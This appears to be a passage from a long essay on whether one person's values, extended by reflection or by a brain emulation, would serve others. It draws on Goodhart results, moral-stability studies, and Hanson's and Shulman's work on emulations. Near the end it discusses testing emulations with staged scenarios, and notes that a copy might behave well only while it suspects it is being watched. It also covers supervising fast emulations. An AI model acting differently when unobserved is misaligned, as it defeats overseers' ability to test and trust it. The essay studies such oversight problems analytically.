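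The argument also applies to a person's own future self. Someone who reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion may have slightly different values afterwards. Anyone who followed the argument to its conclusion would trust only their present self with the future. Carlsmith presents this conclusion as a consequence of the premises, not as his own view. It is absurd enough to suggest that a premise is wrong, though it doesn't show which one.

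His own guesses are much milder. He expects that small variations on one person would often reach the same values, so he rejects the claim that reflection is extremely non-convergent. He would not be surprised if the futures that various other people would choose after reflection were pretty great by his own reflective values. He also thinks that a great many humans would choose futures far better than one full of paperclips. These are impressions, and he says that nobody has yet properly worked out when value fragility should hold.

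### Moral theories in extreme cases

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, argues that human values might separate in this way because people form their moral theories to fit familiar cases. In those cases the theories agree, so utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But Alexander suggests that, taken to an extreme, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

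He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. Further on, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, a long way apart. A passenger who had only travelled the shared stretch might not know which line they were on, just as the woman did not know which principle of honesty she held until her brother made his proposal.

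But few people follow a single moral theory to its extremes. Alexander says that his own intuitions try to follow all the theories at once, so the extreme outcome of each one seems awful to him. If most people are like this, they may all reject the extremes, even though their theories disagree about which extreme is best. They would still have to choose something, and it is unclear whether they would all choose the same compromise.

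### A million possible futures

We can use a simple model to see whether a small difference in values becomes a large loss. Suppose the woman and her brother each score a million possible futures. Each person's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are measured in standard deviations from that person's average. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.9. The woman then chooses the future she scored highest for both of them.

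*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the expected size of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution:

(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

With a million futures, the woman's favourite scores about 4.9 standard deviations above her average. Her brother's expected score for it is 0.9 times hers, or about 4.4. His own favourite would score about 4.9 for him, so he can expect to lose about half a standard deviation if hers is chosen instead. Typically, only about six of the million futures would score above 4.4 for him.

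The brother loses something because his favourite future is probably different from his sister's. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains why the best option on one measure is rarely the best on another, even when the two are closely correlated. The tallest people, for example, are not usually the best basketball players. Very few futures rank near the top for the sister, so it would take luck for one of them to be outstanding in the respects that only her brother cares about. Many more futures rank slightly lower for her, and his favourite is probably among those.

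Searching ten billion futures instead of a million does not change the result much. The largest of ten billion draws is about 6.4 standard deviations above average, according to Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, so the brother would get about 5.8. His loss grows slightly, to about 0.6, but he is much better off than with a million futures. He still gets 90 per cent of what his own favourite would have given him. So extreme optimization doesn't by itself make value fragile.

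The correlation shrinks at the top of the woman's list, but her brother still does better there on average. He gets 2.4 from her top 1 per cent of futures, compared with 1.6 from her top 10 per cent. The correlation within her top 1 per cent is only about 0.54 because she scores all those futures almost equally, so her scores are less useful for predicting which of them he would prefer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when everything is normally distributed, the correlation within the best-scoring slice falls very slowly towards zero as the slice gets thinner.

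### When the correlation itself fails

The loss becomes severe if the siblings agree less about unfamiliar futures than about familiar ones. Suppose that 1,000 of the million futures are unlike anything either sibling has considered. Their scores for these futures are unrelated to each other and spread three times as widely as their other scores, because strange futures can be much better or much worse than ordinary ones. The woman's favourite is then almost certain to be a strange future. Her expected score for it is about 9.7, but her brother's is zero, the same as for a random future. The correlation between their scores across all million futures falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, so a survey of their opinions would probably not reveal the problem.

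Mathematicians describe this danger in terms of tails, the extreme ends of a distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure someone maximizes, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Here M would be the woman's score and G her brother's. If very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of G, a future with an enormous M probably owes it to ξ. With a correlation of 0.9 and heavy-tailed discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that it can be counterproductive to be choosier than taking roughly the top half of the options. To select the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

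Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that closely matches Carlsmith's argument. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as M increases without limit, the expected value of G returns to its average over all the options. The outcome can be even worse when the discrepancy depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which maximizing the measure minimizes the goal. But according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), more optimization generally continues to help if the goal has the heavier tail. So a correlation of 0.9 among ordinary options doesn't determine whether optimizing the measure will lose very little of what matters or all of it.

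Nobody has measured the tails of human disagreement, but two things could make the correlation fall. First, new options can separate things that have always gone together. Her brother's proposal separated the woman's two principles of honesty, and an experience machine would separate pleasure from contact with reality. Second, an optimizer often pushes whatever it doesn't care about to an extreme, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out. If the woman cared nothing for wilderness and her brother loved it, she might give up all of it for a tiny gain in something else. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is enough to establish value fragility in general, and it works best for things that one person doesn't value at all.

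The correlation could also stay high because extremes can go together when one leads to another or when they have a common cause. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* discusses Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, film star, state governor and property millionaire. If success in each field were independent, almost nobody would achieve all four, but his physique got him film roles and his fame helped him win an election.

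A shared brain architecture could be such a common cause for values. If the woman and her brother both recoil from agony because of the same inborn machinery, they should agree about futures full of agony, however strange those futures are in other ways. This would keep people in agreement only on questions where the machinery determines their judgment. The trolley studies suggest that it may do more to determine how people rank bad acts than whether they would commit them.

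### Values that leave room for others

Some people's values can be satisfied with few resources. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be happy with a paperclip maximizer's future, though the maximizer would not be satisfied with one paperclip. Similarly, a person who wants good lives for their family and neighbours could get nearly everything they want from one planet. But others would have to leave them that planet, and the fact that they want little doesn't give anyone else a reason to do so.

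People's wants might also grow as they get richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people with astronomical wealth will spend most of it on whatever they never get enough of. This could be helping others, but it could also be collecting galaxies or building more monuments than a rival.

Direct concern for what other people want is a stronger protection, because it changes what the person in charge aims for. In the example with 1,000 strange futures, suppose the woman adds half of her brother's score to her own before choosing. Her own expected score falls from 9.7 to 8.7, while his rises from 0 to 4.3. He gains far more than she loses because many strange futures are nearly as good for her as her favourite, and some of them are also good for him.

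This protection works only if the concern is strong enough to affect the choice. A person might wish every ant well and still never act differently for an ant's sake. The woman also has to know what her brother wants, and not replace it with what she thinks he should want. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that concern for others' wishes will reliably survive reflection, and compare people who count on it to a six-year-old who is sure that a classmate will be their best friend forever. Wealth also doesn't seem to make people especially generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

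People who care mainly about preventing harm have less to fear from other people's ideal futures. A negative utilitarian would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock, since none of these suffers. According to the argument from extremal Goodhart, B will get something like a random future, which is bad only if B finds random futures bad. But this doesn't reassure anyone who also wants good things to exist, which is nearly everyone. It also fails if the person in charge wants suffering, like Gibbard's Caligula, or tolerates it as a side effect. Nor is the reassurance mutual, because a negative utilitarian's ideal future might be empty, which most other people would consider a catastrophe.

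### Whether ordinary life is a fair guide

People live among billions of others with different values and mostly benefit from it. The researcher Matthew Barnett drew on this fact in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He argued that if adding agents with different values to the world is bad for a person, then ordinary population growth should be bad for everyone already alive, since it reduces each person's share of power. He doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, and concluded that an argument implying otherwise is probably wrong.

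The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that ordinary life is the wrong test, because in familiar conditions people's concerns overlap a lot (almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere) and most people care about one another to some extent. Carlsmith had asked what would happen if one person became dictator of the universe and filled the galaxies with whatever they liked best. Byrnes thought it possible that another person would find the result as bad as galaxies full of paperclips, even if the two get along well now.

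Barnett answered that people are mostly selfish and society works anyway. Bakers sell bread because they want money, and even a completely selfish person has reasons to keep promises and obey the law, since cheats get caught and lose their trading partners. He said he would rather live in an America with the values of the 1950s and four times the income per person than in the America of the 2020s. Byrnes agreed that bakers work for money but thought an economy also needs people who won't steal even when they are sure they would get away with it.

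Byrnes seems right that we can learn little about the extremes from everyday life, where people have never had to find out what their neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators. The incentives Barnett describes depend on people needing one another, and someone with complete control of the future would need nobody. But Barnett's examples do show that people with different values can live well together without first agreeing, provided that power is spread widely enough. Carlsmith similarly suggests that the problem may have less to do with values than with the balance of power.

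### Bargaining over the future

If several people with different values hold power, they can trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade.

The gains from compromise could be enormous in a future with vast resources. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional world, while a minority wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People can also share the same resources. A hedonist and someone who prizes wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each considered such lives 80 per cent as good as their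 own ideal, both would get 80 per cent of what they wanted, compared with 50 per cent if they divided the resources equally.

Trade helps least when people want as much as possible of one very specific thing. If two believers each want the whole universe to worship their own god, no compromise serves both, although either could probably make a deal with an environmentalist. People who agree about almost everything can therefore have less to offer each other than people who care about different things. Classical utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best have this problem, since each would want every galaxy used for a slightly different kind of bliss.

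People who can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats and the rest to do good. If harms count as much as benefits, the future is worth 98 per cent of the maximum. If a harm counts 100 times as much as a benefit of the same size, the future is worth less than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats in depth and aren't sure that any legal system could reliably prevent them.

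Even so, MacAskill has become more optimistic, partly because of the prospect of trade. In an earlier book he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

Trade can't help people who have nothing to offer. If a single person's values shaped the whole future, everyone else would depend on that person's restraint or kindness. A majority could also shut out a minority by banning things that the minority values highly and the majority doesn't care about. The timing of a bargain matters too, because many people would now give up a claim on distant galaxies in exchange for a comfortable life, but once they are rich they may want the galaxies as well. Since people don't yet know what they would value after reflection, they have a reason to agree on terms they could tolerate whatever they turned out to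 want.

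## What follows for emulating one person

A faithful emulation of the woman who values honesty would have a human brain architecture and her learned state, including her memory of the adult who lied to her. If asked about the letters in her dead father's voice, it should answer as she would, apart from noise. The argument from human disagreement gives no reason to doubt this, because people who disagree have lived different lives, while the woman and her emulation share the same life until the moment of copying.

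Her brother has less reason to be reassured, because he disagrees with her about the letters and a more faithful copy of her brain will disagree with him more reliably. This weakens the inference that a mind with a human brain will extend values in ways that other people can accept. In the average country, people divide about evenly over pushing the large person in Footbridge. An emulation's neighbours would need to know whose brain it was to predict its verdict, and about half of them would reject whichever verdict it gave.

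In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define a goal for an AI by relying on a single person. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the proposal, the designer specifies a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI then pursues whatever goal the brain arrives at, or its best estimate of that goal. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI. Besides choosing the right person, the proposal needs that person's reflection to have a definite result.

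### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can estimate how definite people's moral verdicts are by asking for them more than once. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong did this with sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley problem, leaving about a week between sessions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) report in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that 8 to 20 per cent of people, depending on the dilemma, changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice one person to save others. People who switched once were more likely to switch again a week later, which looks more like wavering than a considered change of mind. Rehren (2020) found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as stable as answers to the dilemmas, and that people's reasons could not easily explain the changes.

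Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in varying order to make them harder to recognize. People gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three hard ones. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work.

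We can estimate from these figures that, on the hard pairs, two answers from the same person would differ about 20 per cent of the time, and two answers from different people 40 to 50 per cent of the time. So one person's answers vary a good deal, but much less than answers from different people.

The researchers' own comparison makes people look less consistent. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choice between every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80 per cent of the time on average, and models of two different people agreed 73 per cent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because each model of a session used at most 60 answers, while the models of different people used all their sessions and so contained less random error. When the researchers generated answers from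 a fixed rule, the models of separate sessions still agreed only 89 per cent of the time, so more than half of people's apparent inconsistency could come from the modelling.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They also slightly changed how they weighed the patients' characteristics, since models of sessions further apart agreed less (correlation −0.12). The people with the steadiest answers gradually relied more on the characteristic they considered most important. They may have been working out what they valued or may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone.

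Two accurate emulations of the same person could therefore weigh the patients differently if one was made before the first session and the other after the last. Each should also waver about as often as the person does, so an emulation that gave the same answer every time would be a worse copy.

The wavering does not seem to come from carelessness, since on the hard pairs people spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice. They were also less consistent when the two patients seemed about equally deserving by their own standards. Someone who is indifferent between two patients may not mind which one her emulation chooses, but the choice matters to the patients, as Boerstler and colleagues note. All these studies lasted only weeks, and the participants had nothing at stake. Nobody knows how much one person's verdicts on truly unfamiliar cases would vary over decades.

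### How two copies come apart

Two emulations that start from the same state would stay identical if they received exactly the same inputs and noise, but in practice they would begin to differ almost at once. Hanson's early essay on the economics of emulation, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), describes copies as minds that are identical when created and then diverge with their experiences.

Copies can come into conflict even before their values change. Suppose the woman is married and owns a flat. Both copies remember the wedding and want to go home, but they can't both have that life. Hanson imagines an agreement under which the original keeps her spouse, job and unique possessions while the copy starts from scratch, so their lives would differ sharply from the first day. He also expects that someone with a million copies would try hard to be different from them, including in values. He says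 identical twins likewise differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart, but he cites no study.

Copies can also come to disagree because they consider the same arguments in a different order. Suppose a copy's view of the letters is a number from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and two copies start at 0. Comparing the program to an actor moves a copy 40 per cent of the way from its current view towards 1. Comparing it to a forger moves the copy 40 per cent of the way towards −1. The copy that thinks of the actor first goes to 0.4 and then to −0.16. The copy that thinks of the forger first goes to −0.4 and then to 0.16, so the two end up on opposite sides. If they had given the comparisons equal weight, both would have finished at 0. The effect of order therefore depends on how people reflect, and order does affect even professional philosophers.

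Carlsmith, by contrast, guesses that small variations on one person would often reach the same values. This is somewhat plausible, since two copies of a 40-year-old would share 40 years of memories, habits and loyalties and should start out far more alike than any twins. But the guess is only about small variations. If one copy spends 200 years alone with books while another governs a city, they may no longer be small variations on one person.

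### Running several copies as a test

Emulation would let researchers check Carlsmith's guess by starting several copies from one saved state, letting each reflect separately, and comparing the results. It would also solve a problem in measuring how the presentation of a question affects moral judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that earlier experiments had compared different groups of people, which is a poor way to estimate the extent of the effect. They tested four such effects on the same people instead, but people may remember their first answer. Researchers could avoid this by putting each version of a question to a fresh copy.

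The copies would need different books, companions and methods of reflection. If they all read the same library in the same order, their agreement would reveal little. They should not talk to one another until they had finished, so that none gave in to the majority. A second group of copies, treated as similarly as possible, would show how much of the variation was noise.

A handful of copies would not be enough. Suppose 90 per cent of the ways the woman might reflect lead her to reject the letters and 10 per cent lead her to accept them. The chance that n copies all give the same answer is

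0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ,

which is 35 per cent for ten copies and 4 per cent for thirty.

If thirty copies of her did agree, her values would probably determine the answer, at least for the kinds of reflection the researchers had tried. Her brother would still have no reason to accept that answer, because every copy started with her prejudices and blind spots, which could lead all thirty to the same mistake.

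If the copies disagreed, the researchers could let them compare their reasoning, and one might admit to having missed a fact or made a mistake. If they understood one another's arguments, found no errors and still disagreed, their disagreement would be fundamental, even though they shared an architecture and an entire life up to the moment of copying. This would be stronger evidence against convergence than any disagreement between siblings. The woman's reflected values would also be under-defined, so somebody would have to choose among the copies' answers.

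Running the same test on her brother would show how much the choice of person matters. If her copies mostly agreed with one another, and so did his, but the two groups disagreed, the choice would matter a great deal. If copies of one person varied as much as different people do, choosing the person carefully would achieve little. An obvious drawback of the test is that dozens of minds would have to live through long reflections, and someone would have to decide what happened to them afterwards.

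### A life the original never led

The people who knew the woman could say a lot about how she behaves but less about how she would behave as an emulation, because almost everything about that life would be new. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to be temporary copies that finish a short task and then end. He expects a typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed, so it would experience a year in less than nine hours.

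Suppose the woman promised to ring her brother every Sunday. After the copying, two minds remember making that promise, and it is unclear whether both must keep it. If the emulation runs at a thousand times human speed, it experiences about 19 years between one Sunday and the next. The woman's record shows that she keeps her promises, but not what she would think she owed her brother in these circumstances.

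Death would be just as unfamiliar to an emulation. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a short-lived copy as a part of their life that they choose not to remember. This could lead them to act in ways that alarm everyone else. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines a country that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own population in return. Ordinary people would see that loss as a catastrophe, but copies who were used to deletion and could soon be replaced might think it no worse than an ordinary day. Those copies could have started with the same fear of death and wish to protect their country as anyone else.

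An emulation might also be able to edit itself. Shulman suggests that researchers could alter the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these changes to impair the mind or make it ill, but some might make it more productive. The woman has never had to decide whether to remove her own guilt. If she made herself a little less troubled by lying, she might also become less inclined to reverse the change.

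Great influence would be another new condition. The woman has never padded an expenses claim, but she has always lived among people who could catch her, fire her or stop speaking to her. Her honesty may not depend on this, but we can't tell from her record whether it does.

Tests could fill some of the gaps. Shulman proposes putting copies through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations while observing their software directly. Researchers could give a copy what seemed to be enormous power and see what it did. But the copy might suspect a test. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, and to be especially loyal in unusual situations because they suspect a simulation. That would be useful while the suspicion lasted, but a copy that behaved well because it thought it was being watched might behave differently once it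 was sure the situation was real.

### Whom the market would copy

Hanson doubts that safety would decide who gets emulated. In his 1994 essay, emulations can copy themselves whenever a copy could earn enough to cover its costs. Their numbers grow and wages fall, until most workers are copies of the few capable people willing to work for very little. Investors speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because such people are the most likely to repay a loan.

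This can happen without any individual's values changing. Suppose one emulation in a thousand has an unusual attitude to work and death, and the ratio of its kind to the rest grows by 10 per cent with each round of copying. Its kind would be a majority after 73 rounds. Even if every emulation were a perfect copy of a real person, most of the population would then have values that few people ever held.

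Human disagreement makes this selection possible. Hanson suspected that people's values are already varied and flexible enough to meet the demand, so nobody would need to reshape emulations by force. If all humans extended their values the same way, it would matter much less whom the investors chose.

According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects the whole economy to descend from the copied brains of between a few hundred and a thousand people, which he thinks would supply all the variety it needed. He calls the copies of one person a clan, and in *The Age of Em* most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. Their members tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, religious and married, and they may work 12 hours a day. A critical post on the economics site Econlib (2016) argues that Hanson's own premises imply a bleaker outcome, in which employers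 who could copy anyone would prefer the most "robot-like" people, who have little personal life and serve without complaint.

Shulman expects the best candidates for copying to combine productivity with suitable values and beliefs about personal identity, because many of the economic gains depend on copies who don't object to being deleted. Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives being copied and deleted, so a belief that many careful people reject could become nearly universal among emulations.

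Hanson argues that total wealth would rise in the future he forecasts and that good policy could make almost everyone better off. He also thinks that most of the emulations would consider their lives worth living. All of this could be true even if the market did not choose emulations for how well their values suited other people.

### Choosing one person carefully

The most direct response is to pick someone trustworthy to emulate rather than leave the choice to the market. Shulman concludes that humanity might do best to shape the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation. This would probably help, because people differ in honesty and kindness, and those who know them can often tell. But a committee choosing whom to emulate would use its own idea of good character, so people who disagreed with the committee might well disagree with the emulation too.

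Shulman also describes a way to stop an emulation of a well-chosen person from changing. Researchers save the emulation in a state they have tested, make copies that work for a short time, then delete the copies and start again from the saved state. Billions of copies could run a government or an army without their values drifting. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and he thinks competition would favour such groups.

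Resetting limits how far copies diverge, but it also limits how long they can reflect. A copy that lasts a day can't spend a century thinking about what it values, and whatever it works out disappears with it unless someone adds it to the saved state. If the woman was wrong about something on the day of the scan, every copy would be wrong about it indefinitely. It is hard to see how a designer could keep an emulation's values fixed and also let them improve without deciding in advance which changes count as improvements.

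In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that repeatedly resetting copies to a single saved state would also make a group less innovative. Copies learn different things as they adapt to different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. He doubts that shared values would achieve as much as Shulman hopes, since even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. Property rights, contracts and trade already allow people with different values to cooperate, and he expects them to work for emulations with fewer drawbacks. He accepts that groups of emulations might be somewhat larger than human organizations, but sees no reason to expect them to encompass a whole civilization.

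### Emulating many people

If one person's values are a poor guide to everyone else's, a natural alternative is to emulate many people and let them bargain, using moral trade where their aims differ. A random sample of 100 people would have a 99 per cent chance of including someone who held any given view shared by 5 per cent of humanity. Someone in the negotiations would then object to a plan that the woman and all her copies thought harmless.

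Copying makes it hard to keep such a bargain fair. If every emulation had one vote, whoever made the most copies would win. Hanson expects that rule to work badly and suggests weighting votes by speed, though this would require intrusive monitoring. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics. Giving each original person a fixed share of the votes, however many copies they made, would remove the incentive to multiply. But the copies would then have to agree on how to use their share, which might not be possible after a few centuries apart.

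Bargains also need enforcement. Shulman describes how two countries that distrust each other could police a treaty with teams of copies from both sides. The inspectors would work inside a program whose code both sides could read. They could send only short, public messages, and each could raise the alarm if another cheated. Returning them regularly to a saved state would keep them from carrying secrets home. Each side would need to trust its own copies, but the two sides wouldn't need to share values.

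### Limiting what an emulation may decide

One can also leave an emulation's values alone and restrict its authority. The woman's emulation might be free to answer questions, manage a budget and write to its family. It would need other people's consent for anything irreversible or unlike the situations in which people had seen her act. This approach requires the least knowledge of how she would extend her values. It guards against a bad choice of person, a copy that has drifted, and questions to which her values give no definite answer. But it loses part of the appeal of a capable emulation, because other people must decide the cases where they might most want help.

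For decisions that affect everyone, it seems safest to start with limits on what an emulation may decide. Choosing the person carefully would make those limits less likely to be needed, and a bargain among many people could settle the matters kept from the emulation. But the limits work only if they are enforced. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed experiences nearly three years in the day its supervisor takes to reply. Shulman adds that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country with strict rules could soon fall far behind one without them and might abandon the rules to keep up.

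The supervisors might therefore have to be emulations running at a similar speed. If they were all copies of one person, everyone would be relying on that person's judgment again. Teams drawn from many people would reduce this danger but not remove it. As Shulman points out, the power to have a loyal copy watch every citizen could uphold a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.
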